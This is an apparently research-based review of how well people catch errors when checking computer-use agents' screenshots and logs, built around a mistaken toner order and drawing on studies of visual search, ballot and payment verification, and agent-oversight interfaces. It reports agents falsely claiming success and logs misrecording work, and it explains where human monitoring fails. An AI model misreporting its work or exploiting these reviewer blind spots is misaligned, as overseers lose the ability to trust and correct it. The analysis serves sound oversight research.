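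The same thing seems to happen in hospitals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal work of a screening service over nine months. With these included, roughly 1% of the service's cases had cancer. The radiologists found 35 of the 50 cancers, or 70%. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and found an average of 88%, equivalent to 44 of the 50. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven can't have been especially hard to see.

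The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient would be called back because of their readings, which could have made them readier to flag a doubtful case. False alarms were somewhat more common in the laboratory (27% against 20%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Evans and colleagues point out that readers should, if anything, have been more motivated in the clinic.

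Part of the effect in quick laboratory searches comes from people pressing the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) asked 20 people to look for tools among other objects, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays containing a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, correction possible |
|---|---|---|
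| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People who had got used to pressing "absent" often realised a moment too late that they had seen a tool. This is encouraging for screenshot review, where going back a frame is easy. But Fleck and Mitroff expected radiologists to escape the effect because they work slowly, and the mammogram study later suggested that they don't. Slowing people down doesn't reliably help in the laboratory either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forced slower responses and searching in pairs, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also raised false alarms. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses to wandering attention, which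 more time wouldn't necessarily prevent.

The rate of agent errors depends on the agent and the job. In the OSWorld runs described earlier, about one success claim in five was false, far above the 1% in these experiments. Routine orders probably go wrong less often. As agents improve, reviewers will see fewer errors and may miss a larger share of them.

Any one kind of error is rarer than errors overall. In a screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item, players spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science. An unwanted monthly payment could easily be as rare as the second group, even for a reviewer who finds a wrong amount every week.

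### The ticked box

Suppose the reviewer opens frame 24 and checks the amount and the payee. Their eyes pass over the "repeat monthly" box just below the amount, but they could still miss the tick. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) explains why. The eyes rest on one spot for about a quarter of a second. In one of the paper's sample displays, about 17 letters are close enough to that spot for a viewer to identify any one of them, but there is time to identify 12 at most. Attention also goes first to whatever resembles the target, and a tick doesn't resemble a payee's name or a sum of money.

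Even if the reviewer's attention lands on the box, they may move on before working out that it matters. This is more likely when the target is vaguely defined. *How did I miss that?* (2017) reports an experiment in which people searched for particular objects and also for anything in certain broad categories. When the category targets were rarer than the particular objects, people missed 37.5% of them, compared with 5% of the particular objects. "Order 12 cartridges" gives the reviewer a particular thing to check, while "anything else that's wrong" is a very broad category.

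The comparison with the gorilla is weakest on expectation, because a reviewer knows there may be an error, and a warning usually reduces inattentional blindness. But in a more recent study, *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, Rensink (2025) showed people a test item on half of 300 trials while they tracked other things on the screen. They must have come to expect it, yet they still missed it on some trials. Rensink concludes that the cause is a lack of attention, not a lack of expectation.

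In another experiment, people were asked to look for danger. They saw photographs taken from inside a car, for only 1.5 seconds each, and judged whether the road was safe. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* recounts that 10% of them did not report a child running towards the road, and more than half did not report an adult or a child standing close by it. A reviewer can look at frame 24 for as long as they like. The tick is also visible in every frame up to the payment in frame 38, so they have many more chances to see it than anyone had with the gorilla. I therefore expect reviewers to miss the tick less often than the radiologists missed the gorilla, but none of these experiments measured how much less often.

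A reviewer who has overlooked a monthly payment box once will presumably look for it next time, but this may not help them notice the next unfamiliar error. In 2010 Simons made a sequel to the gorilla film for viewers who knew that a gorilla was coming. Simons writes in *But Did You See the Gorilla?* that these viewers overlooked other unexpected events because they were watching so intently for the gorilla.

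## Studies of people checking names, amounts and selections

Much like the reviewer, voters, bank customers and people entering data know what a value should be and have to notice if a machine shows them the wrong one. In several experiments, researchers secretly changed the displayed value and counted how many people noticed. The results are the closest available evidence on errors (a) and (b) in the toner order (the 21 cartridges and the payment to Northgate Office Services).

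In the flicker task, people see both versions of the picture, but a voter or bank customer usually sees only the wrong version and has to compare it with what they remember choosing or with something on paper. A reviewer does the same when checking a single frame against the manager's instruction.

### Votes that changed on the review screen

Many electronic voting machines show voters a review screen listing all their choices before they cast the ballot. Everett (2007), in *The Usability of Electronic Voting Machines and How Votes Can Be Changed*, ran mock elections on a machine that sometimes showed a false list. In one experiment, the list left out or added two or eight whole contests, and 17 of the 53 people (32%) who saw an altered list noticed. In the next, the machine switched one, two or eight votes to another candidate or to no candidate, and 37 of 100 people noticed.

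The instructions gave people no reason to suspect that the list might be wrong. Everett told them about the changes in a questionnaire, and counted them as having noticed if they then said they had. Some may have said yes to avoid looking careless, so the true figures could be lower.

People were not much more likely to notice eight wrong votes than one. With one change, 29% noticed, compared with 39% with two and 44% with eight, and these differences could be due to chance. If people had a separate 29% chance of spotting each change, about 94% would have spotted at least one of the eight. Everett concludes that people either checked the screen carefully or didn't, and that the number of changes hardly mattered for those who didn't.

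Yet 95% of the people in that experiment said they had checked their ballot somewhat or very carefully.

In *Now Do Voters Notice Review Screen Anomalies?* (2009), Campbell and Byrne tried to make the errors easier to see. They told 108 voters to check that the list was accurate, both beforehand and on the review screen. They also added each candidate's party to the list and coloured any contest without a vote bright red-orange. This time 50% of the voters noticed the changes.

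Most of the improvement seems to have come from the colour. When the machine had blanked a vote, 61% of people noticed, compared with 38% in Everett's experiment. When it had switched a vote to another candidate, 39% noticed, compared with 35% before. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people, but the instructions and party labels don't seem to have helped people much in noticing switched votes. The same colouring on a cart page would draw attention to an empty quantity box but not to one that wrongly says 21.

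Two-thirds of Campbell and Byrne's voters said they had checked the screen very carefully. About 29% of that group missed the changes, as did about 86% of those who said they had checked somewhat carefully. Voters who noticed the changes spent an average of 130 seconds on the review screen, and those who didn't spent 40. That doesn't prove that more time helps, because someone who finds a wrong vote will naturally stay longer to work out what happened.

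### Looking and detecting

A voter can miss an error by not looking at the ballot, or by looking and not noticing it. A single figure such as 37% combines the two cases. Reminders may help voters who don't look, but those who look and still miss the error need an easier way to compare the ballot with their choices.

Paper ballots make it easier to separate the two, because an observer can see whether someone examines the sheet. With a ballot-marking device, the voter makes choices on a touch screen, the machine prints them, and the voter carries the printout to a scanner. The printout is the official vote, so a compromised machine could change the vote by showing the right choices on the screen and printing different ones.

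Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, had 108 people vote on a machine that did this. The ballots had either five or 40 contests, and the machine changed either one vote or 40% of them. Only 25 people examined the printout, and 19 of those 25 found at least one wrong vote:

share who detect = share who look × share of lookers who detect

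17.6% = 23.1% × 76%

The researchers conclude that most voters can find errors but don't try to. Written and spoken reminders raised the share of people who looked from 2% to 44%. People were also more likely to look at a short ballot (33%) than a long one (14%), so people reviewing 40 screenshots may be less likely to look carefully than those reviewing a few.

The 76% is less certain than the other figures. It comes from only 25 people, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 55% to 91%. People who choose to check a ballot are probably more careful than average, so people who check only after being persuaded might do worse.

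*Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* describes a 2019 experiment by Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, in which 241 people voted at a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They used real voting machines and a ballot of 13 contests from the city's 2018 election. Every printed ballot contained one wrong vote. An observer noted who examined the printout for at least two seconds, and the researchers recorded who told a poll worker about the error.

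| What voters received | Voters | Looked at the printout | Reported the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| A reminder to check, before voting | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| At the scanner: "the paper ballot is the official record of your vote" | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| At the scanner: "Have you carefully reviewed each selection?" | 31 | 39% | 13% |
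| A written list of candidates, plus the "official record" reminder | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| A written list of candidates, plus the "carefully reviewed" question | 21 | 95% | 86% |

Without a reminder, about 17% of the voters who looked at the printout reported the error, assuming that everyone who reported it had looked. When a poll worker told voters at the scanner that the printout was the official record, nearly all of them looked at it, but still only about 17% of those who looked reported anything, so the reminder got people to look at the printout but not to check it.

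With this reminder, looking rose from 40% to 92%, but reports rose only slightly, and that rise could be due to chance. Measuring only looking would therefore make the reminder seem very successful.

The 17% in Ann Arbor is still far below the 76% in the experiment by Kortum and colleagues. Two seconds is a short time to count as having looked at a ballot. Some of Kortum's voters also had as many as 16 wrong votes to find, though Everett's results suggest that this wouldn't help much. The most important difference is probably that all of Kortum's voters carried a written list of the candidates they were supposed to choose, while most people in Ann Arbor had only their memory.

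### Why people don't look

The Center for Civic Design's *How voters review and verify ballots* describes interviews and observations in which most voters trusted the machine to print what they had chosen, as they would trust a printer at home. The instructions had told them to check the screen before printing, so that check seemed like the last one. Fewer than half realised that the paper was the vote that would count.

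A reviewer of the toner order could easily make the same mistake as a voter who checks the screen but ignores the printout. They might carefully check the quantity in frame 9, while it is still correct, and move on without seeing the later value that the shop acted on.

Bernhard and colleagues relate the problem to post-completion errors, in which people achieve their main goal and forget a step that follows. In Everett's second experiment on altered votes, 6% of people walked away before pressing the button that cast their ballot. An agent's "done" message probably has a similar effect, because whoever wanted the toner may feel that the job is over before they open the first frame.

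The timing of a reminder therefore matters. In Ann Arbor, the sign and the reminder before voting made no significant difference, and 11 of the 30 people in the sign group never noticed the sign. The reminders that seemed to help came after the machine had printed the ballot and before the voter scanned it. For a screenshot reviewer, the equivalent moment is just before they approve the result, with the final cart page or payment confirmation in front of them. A general warning shown when they open the trace would be more like the reminder before voting.

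### A written list to check against

In Everett's experiment with switched votes, 60% of people who had a full list of candidates to vote for noticed the changes, compared with 18% of people who chose for themselves. In her experiment with missing and added contests, the figures were 52% and 12%. A list lets people compare two things in front of them instead of remembering 20 or more choices.

Some of this advantage may come from the assignment itself, because people told to vote for strangers may check more carefully that they have followed their instructions. Bernhard and colleagues raise this possibility about their own randomly generated lists. This matters less when applying the result to agents, since a reviewer is also checking whether the agent followed instructions.

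To be useful, the list also has to match what the person wanted. In Ann Arbor, eight of the 34 people who received a list voted differently from it, mostly for Democrats. Only one of those eight noticed the error, compared with 73% of the 26 who followed the list. Similarly, if the manager changed the quantity in a phone call, the written instruction would do little to help the person reviewing the order.

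Lists that told people to skip some contests helped less than full lists. With such a list, 31% of Everett's voters noticed the changes. In Campbell and Byrne's experiment, 42% did, compared with 44% of people with no list, though the differences between groups in that experiment could be due to chance. It isn't clear why these lists helped less. Someone who has left several contests blank on purpose may be less surprised by one more blank, but that wouldn't explain missing a vote for the wrong candidate.

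People do extremely well when they have a full list and are required to check against it. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) had every participant compare the printout with the list they had voted from. Participants made four mistakes across 1,440 contests, an accuracy of 99.8%. Ballot length and the number and location of changes made no difference.

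That accuracy includes contests the machine had left alone, which are easy to get right, so it isn't the share of wrong votes that people caught. For instance, if the machine had altered 100 of the 1,440 votes and all four mistakes were misses, people would have caught 96%. Even so, people did far better than in the library, where 7% reported an error without any help. Ordinary adults can find a wrong name on a long list if they know to look for it and have the right names beside it.

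This is encouraging for error (a), because "12" is short, the instruction states it plainly, and 21 is clearly a different number. A reviewer who checks each value in the instruction against frame 22, the last frame in the shop, should almost always catch the mistake. Reviewers are more likely to miss it because they never make that comparison, either because they have already seen the right number in frame 9 or because they are paging through to see whether anything looks odd.

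### Position and prominence

The evidence is mixed on whether people check the top of a list more carefully than the bottom. In Ann Arbor, people noticed errors more often in contests near the top of the ballot. Without any reminders, five of the 37 people with a wrong vote in one of the first five contests identified it in the exit survey, compared with two of the other 54. Campbell and Byrne saw a weak tendency in the same direction. Everett saw the opposite, with 31% of people noticing changes in the top half and 44% in the bottom half, though that difference wasn't reliable either.

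The Ann Arbor result may be due mainly to people's interest in the contests rather than to the contests' position. The first five included those for governor and US senator, which people presumably cared about more than the local offices further down. This fits the flicker experiments, in which people found changes faster in the parts of a picture that interested them.

In Ann Arbor, nine voters who had chosen a single party throughout noticed that the machine had given one of their votes to a different party, and six of the nine said they noticed because of the party label. They didn't need to remember the candidate's name, because any other party on the sheet had to be wrong. A payment page sometimes has a similar cue. If the company has paid Northgate Office Supplies every month for years and the bank labels the payee as new, that label is a much stronger clue than the last word of the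 name.

People who notice a wrong value sometimes suspect themselves rather than the machine. Of the 44 people who mentioned a discrepancy in the Ann Arbor exit survey, five thought they might have made the mistake themselves. A manager who sees 21 in the cart might likewise wonder whether she asked for 21, which is another reason to keep the instruction in view.

### Account numbers that are nearly right

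The candidates on a ballot usually have quite different names. Bank customers face a harder comparison when they are asked to confirm a payment by text message. The message contains the amount, the destination account number and a one-time code, and the customer is supposed to check the details before typing the code into the bank's website. If malicious software on the computer has redirected the payment, the website may look normal, but the message will show the account that the bank is about to pay.

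In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) changed the account number in the message used to authorize a payment and recorded whether participants still confirmed it. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) reports the results of this experiment. When half of the digits were wrong, 21% of people failed to notice. When only one digit in eight was wrong, 61% of the altered payments went through.

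The difference between these figures helps show how many people skipped the account number and how many read it but missed the change. Someone who copies the code without reading the account number will miss any change, however large. If people were equally diligent in both conditions, no more than about 21% can have skipped the number. The other 40 percentage points must then come from people who read at least some of it and would have caught a larger change, but didn't compare it closely enough to catch one digit.

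A written reference is therefore less useful when the right and wrong values look alike. These customers had typed the correct number moments earlier. Alzomai and colleagues think there is a basic limit to how reliably people can check long strings of digits, and expect the problem to get worse with international account numbers, which can have up to 34 characters. They also point out that checking is tolerable for one payment but tedious for every payment, so people may stop doing it.

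Cryptocurrency thieves exploit the same weakness. An account's address is a long string of characters, and wallet software often shows only the beginning and end. *There Will Be Spam*, a 2026 paper on blockchain transactions, describes "address poisoning", in which attackers generate an address whose first and last characters match those of an address the victim deals with. They then send the victim a transaction from the lookalike address, sometimes for an amount of zero, so that the address appears in the victim's payment history. The next time the victim pays their usual contact, they may copy the wrong address from that history.

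Some victims could not have seen the difference without opening the full address, because the wallet had hidden the characters that differed. The losses show that some people pay lookalike addresses, but we can't calculate a miss rate from the amounts stolen. The blockchain doesn't record how many others saw the false entry and avoided it, or never needed to copy an address.

The wrong payee in the toner order is a lookalike of this kind, although nobody designed it as a trap. "Northgate Office Supplies" and "Northgate Office Services" are the same length and differ only in five letters near the end. If the bank's page cuts long names short, the reviewer may see "Northgate Office S…" in every frame, which could be either company.

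Error (b) is therefore probably harder to catch than error (a), even for a reviewer who has the instruction beside them. They can compare 12 with 21 at a glance, but they have to read the payee's name to the end, and they have less reason to because the name seems right from the first word. The different meanings of "supplies" and "services" should make them easier to compare than digits, which mean nothing individually. But both words suit an office company, so someone who reads for the general sense could accept either. None of these experiments tested similar company names, so we can't say how many reviewers would miss error (b).

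### Typing a value instead of looking at it

People who enter research data have a well-established alternative to checking by eye. In double entry, someone types all the data a second time, and software flags every mismatch between the two versions. *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* reports an experiment in which 412 undergraduates tried to find and correct errors planted in 20 data sheets. Each student used one of four methods: double entry, checking by eye, reading the data aloud to a partner, or reading it aloud alone. Double entry was substantially more accurate than checking by eye, but slower.

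Double entry probably has an advantage because the person only types the values and the software compares them. To type a value, a person has to read all of it, including the middle digits. The software is no more likely to overlook one wrong digit than eight. The method can still fail if the typist misreads the original in the same way both times.

Alzomai and colleagues proposed something similar for bank payments. The customer would photograph the payment page with their phone, and software would read the account number from the photo and compare it with the one in the bank's message. In a trial with 12 people, the software read the details correctly in 49 of 60 photos. Text recognition has improved much since 2010, and a screenshot is easier for software to read than a photo of a monitor.

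In the toner session, a reviewer could type "12" and "Northgate Office Supplies" from the manager's instruction, and software could compare them with the text in the last frames from the shop and the bank. It would flag the "21", and also "Services" if the bank's page showed the full name. Nobody has tested this with agent traces, and it would take longer than paging through the frames. It would also check only the fields the reviewer typed, and someone working from the instruction would have no reason to type anything about the "repeat monthly" box.

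## Studies of people reviewing and watching computer-use agents

Someone checking an agent's work has a final answer, a log and perhaps dozens of screenshots, and first has to decide which of them to look at, whereas a voter checking a printout has one sheet of paper and knows what should be on it. Several research groups have studied people checking agents' work. Most of the studies are small, but they show a good deal about how errors get past reviewers.

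### Four kinds of miss

Suppose the office manager approves the toner session with all three errors in it. She may have read only the final message and never opened the frames that show the errors. She may have opened frame 15 without noticing the 21. She may have read "Northgate Office Services" and thought it was fine. Or an error may not be visible in any frame, as when the bank's page cuts off the payee's name after "Northgate Office S".

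Only frame 15 is a case of blindness, because the error was on the screen and she didn't see it. A box around the 21 might help a reviewer who looks at the frame but misses the number, but not one who never opens the frame.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know whether the evidence was in the frames, whether the person looked at it, and how they interpreted it. Most studies record only the person's final verdict and sometimes what they said while they worked.

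### Using Magentic-UI on everyday tasks

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran their three studies with employees of a large technology company who all had some experience with AI agents. In Magentic-UI, users can click an icon next to an action in the text log to open the matching screenshot.

In the first study, participants had an agent work on three tasks at once, much as people might leave one working while they do something else. The agent was to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, save all the tuna appetizer recipes from a website to a file, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again, but the result was still wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza order, five of ten at the recipes and ten of twelve at the aquarium passes.

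These figures aren't miss rates, because a person may notice an error and still fail to fix it. In the aquarium task, six people worked with an agent that couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three of them noticed, but none of those three arrived at the right answer.

The failed pizza order is the closest of these cases to the wrong toner quantity. The participant believed a log that listed one more item than the cart held. It isn't clear whether they also looked at the cart, so they may have missed the error because they didn't check the page or because they looked at it and didn't notice.

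Other participants noticed a problem but accepted it. One saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and considered that "probably good enough". Another saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Better highlighting would have made little difference to either of them.

In most of the failed recipe searches, the appetizer section's heading was visible, but the agent hadn't scrolled down to the examples below it, so the missing recipes probably didn't appear in any screenshot. A reviewer could have caught the error only by noticing the heading and wondering what was below it.

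The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Washington residents must tick a box on the aquarium's website, so the evidence of this assumption was a box the agent had left empty. The "repeat monthly" box in the toner order is the same kind of problem in reverse.

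### Three designs with annotated screenshots

In the second study, 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, judged whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were correct. They could always open the full trace, and they also had one of three summaries. One was a flowchart that showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. Another, the citation design, was a short text with clickable phrases. The third, the specification, was a checklist of what a correct answer required, followed by a list of the agent's assumptions. Clicking on a summary opened the relevant screenshots, on which the researchers had marked the important information in yellow by hand.

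Each person judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each design. They could also say they had too little information to decide, and the researchers counted that response as correct for some tasks.

| Summary | Correct on wrong answers | Correct on right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
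| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The specification looks clearly better than the flowchart, but the figures for wrong answers are based on few judgments (9, 12 and 15 correct out of 23). Each design also had its own tasks, so the errors in the specification tasks may have been easier to find. People also spent longer with the specification, which could have helped.

All three designs had yellow marks on the screenshots, so the comparison can't show whether the marks helped. People accepted many wrong answers even though someone had marked the relevant parts of the screenshots.

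Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. That may be why the flowchart did worst, since it shows the steps but leaves out most of the details. A flowchart of the toner order might correctly show the agent opening the shop, adding toner, entering the address and placing the order, but it wouldn't show the 21.

Five participants didn't open some of the screenshots, and others missed something but believed they had checked thoroughly. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't count how many wrong verdicts each cause produced, so we can't tell how much of the flowchart's 61% error rate came from change blindness.

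When Magentic-UI had captured a page before it finished loading, or had cited text without scrolling to it, the researchers took the missing screenshot themselves. Participants therefore had evidence that an ordinary reviewer would not find in any frame, which affects how well the results apply to ordinary reviews.

The researchers also based the marks and checklists on the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the checklist did too. For the toner order, such a checklist could have a tick next to "order 12 cartridges" because the trace wrongly recorded an order of 12.

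### The controlled comparison

The third study compared an interface much like the usual one, with the full text log and all the screenshots, to a new one that combined the more successful ideas. The new interface added highlights to the log and screenshots, a checklist of requirements, a list of assumptions and a short summary, with links between them and to the original websites. In the checklist, a green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark that this was unknown, and a red cross that the evidence contradicted it.

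Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with each interface. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers asked participants to spend about five minutes on each task and let them use the web freely.

Accuracy was 72.9% with the usual interface and 77.1% with the new one, or 35 and 37 correct judgments out of 48. The published averages also reveal where the two extra correct judgments came from. For instance, an average confidence of 3.64 among people who accepted a wrong answer fits 11 ratings that add up to 40. Working through the other averages in the same way gives these totals:

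| | Usual interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People missed the same number of errors with the new interface as with the usual one, and the improvement in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. With the new interface, they found errors about 40 seconds faster, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the answer was right.

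Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as effect sizes, which make it possible to compare results measured in different units. The measure they use, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results typically vary, with a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. For confidence when people accepted a wrong answer:

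*g* = 0.96 × (4.82 − 3.64) / 1.34 ≈ 0.85

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The increase in confidence is therefore large, the time saved in finding errors is medium (−0.65, where negative means faster), and the difference in accuracy is just below the threshold for small (0.18).

All of these estimates are very uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The 95% interval for confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be almost nothing or more than twice the estimate. The interval for time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new interface could have slowed people down slightly. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which includes anything from a medium-sized loss to a large gain. The calculation for confidence also treats the 22 ratings as if they came from 22 different people, so the true uncertainty there is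 probably greater.

The researchers suspect that the green ticks made people more confident. This seems plausible, since a column of ticks makes a task look finished, and one participant justified a verdict by saying that the requirements and assumptions all made sense. Misplaced confidence could do harm outside the laboratory, because a reviewer who has no doubts has no reason to look again before paying an invoice.

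The highlights may have had a different effect from the ticks. One participant, who had struggled to find a small detail on a busy screenshot in the usual interface, found the highlights especially helpful. Another thought they might have missed something without the highlights. Perhaps the highlights helped people see details while the ticks encouraged them to accept the answer, and the two effects cancelled out. The experiment can't test this because the highlights always came with the checklist and the links. Measuring the effect of the highlights alone would require a version of the usual interface with only highlights added.

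The tasks were also easier to check independently than the toner order, because they were factual questions. Many participants looked up the answers themselves, and the researchers think this may have evened out the results for the two interfaces. The manager can't check a payment by making it again, although she could look at the bank's list of scheduled payments.

### The frames people don't open

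Most frames contain little that a reviewer needs. For *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), two researchers labeled every step in 96 web-agent sessions. The sessions averaged about 12 steps, of which only three, or 25%, contained anything needed to check the final answer. In the rest, the agent was mostly loading homepages, scrolling, or trying things that didn't work. At the same rate, about ten of the 40 frames in the toner session would matter.

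Zhang and colleagues built software that picks out the important pages and reopens them as working web pages, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. It found 86% of the pages that the researchers had labelled as necessary and left out the rest. In a trial with 14 people, the software reduced the time and effort they needed for the tasks they completed correctly, but this doesn't show that they missed fewer errors.

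Software that chooses pages because they support the agent's answer may also fail to highlight other details on those pages that matter. It would probably select the bank's payment form, which supports the claim that the agent paid the invoice. But it probably wouldn't highlight the "repeat monthly" box, because the claim doesn't depend on it.

*AgentGUI* (2026) describes another trial of a viewer for agent sessions, in which eight people answered 14 or 15 prepared questions about each session they saw. The researchers measured how quickly and accurately people found the information. Like the cue words in the flicker task, the questions told people what to look for, so a viewer could do well on this test without helping people notice errors they hadn't been asked about.

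People who read only an agent's final message see very little of its work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a language model given only a coding agent's final report could reconstruct just about a fifth of the action log. The reports were about equally incomplete whether or not a person later had to correct the agent's work, so a sparse report is a poor guide to which sessions need a closer look.

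Interviews suggest that many people choose not to monitor agents closely. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched agents at work. Afterwards, many spot-checked the results, or took a sensible plan or a passed test as a sign that the work was right. One reported caring only about the end result, while another read and approved every line of code. The interviews describe these habits but can't show how many errors each one lets through.

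Several participants in the first Magentic-UI study likewise checked the final result first and looked further only if something seemed wrong. This could catch an absurd total, but "I ordered the toner and paid the invoice" contains no sign of any of the three errors.

### Silent and visible failures

The study that best shows where checking fails, *Looks Fine to Me*, is about code. Each of its 36 participants did six short Python tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, the defect was silent, meaning the code was wrong but passed the check.

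In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident about faulty code as about code they had repaired.

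The researchers also traced how far people got in each task. The 43 failures break down as follows:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required automatic check | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced a result that revealed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
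| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, people never produced a result that could have revealed the defect. Only five failures occurred after people had produced such a result and not recognised that it showed a defect. Those five may not have been change blindness, because someone can read an output of 40 correctly without realising that it should be zero.

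Eye tracking might have settled this, but the researchers used it to measure how often and how far people's eyes moved. These measures didn't reliably distinguish the tasks in which people fixed the defect from those in which they missed it, and they don't show whether anyone looked straight at the faulty line, as many of the radiologists did with the gorilla. The study is therefore good evidence of who didn't run a useful test, but much weaker evidence of who didn't see the defect and who saw it but misunderstood it.

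Reviewing screenshots is easier in one respect, because the wrong quantity is already visible and the reviewer doesn't need a clever test to expose it. But there is still a difference between a general check, such as paging through the frames for anything odd, and a specific one, such as comparing frame 22 with the instruction.

People can get better at choosing their checks. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had performed. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but more of their checks targeted the requirements, and they better recognised what the results meant. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Their confidence in faulty code remained high.

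A visible failure may also make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible one, but in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, a few good sessions could make a reviewer less careful, in addition to the low-prevalence effect that makes rare errors harder to find.

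### Watching an agent at work

Some people supervise an agent while it works instead of reviewing its work afterwards. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 22 people each did eight online tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's web agent, Operator, on eight others by watching recordings. They could pause the recordings, and they skipped ahead if they disagreed with what Operator was doing. Each website contained one of 16 manipulative designs.

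| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Extra item slipped into the cart | 70% | 100% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Supervisors did better on ten of the 16 designs and worse on two. On the other four, everyone avoided the manipulation in both conditions. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so the individual comparisons are rough.

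The preselected setting is much like the "repeat monthly" box, so the 80% seems encouraging, although people could avoid a manipulative design without noticing it. Supervisors often stopped the task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and stopping also kept them from falling for the design.

Operator's requests for confirmation may have contributed to this success. In an earlier, unsupervised part of the study, it stopped on the page with the selected setting to ask for confirmation. Supervisors nearly always examined the agent's actions when it asked them to. Someone reviewing the toner order afterwards gets no such prompt and can't stop the payment by ending the session.

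People were a little less aware of manipulation when supervising the agent. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Four said they had looked only at the product the agent chose, and two had inspected only the browser tab it opened. One said they "did not even see" the other products. This sounds like inattentional blindness if those products were on the screen, but not if they were in a tab the person never looked at. The study relied on what people remembered after each task, which can't always distinguish these two cases.

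The split screen was also a problem for eight people, who said they switched back and forth between the agent's written plan and its actions in the browser, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. They may not have been looking at the browser when those changes happened. A reviewer with saved frames can go back, so speed should matter less, but dividing attention between text and pictures could still be difficult. In the controlled Magentic-UI study, where nothing moved unless the participant clicked on it, one person found it hard to track changes across all the parts of the new interface.

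The way people divide work with an agent may have more effect on which errors they encounter than on how well they handle them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four ways of supervising agents on live websites with 48 people. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but people weren't correspondingly better at intervening when such an action became visible. Whether they intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a decision was needed. The manager might well pause when the agent presses "Pay", but nothing prompts her to consider the "repeat monthly" box.

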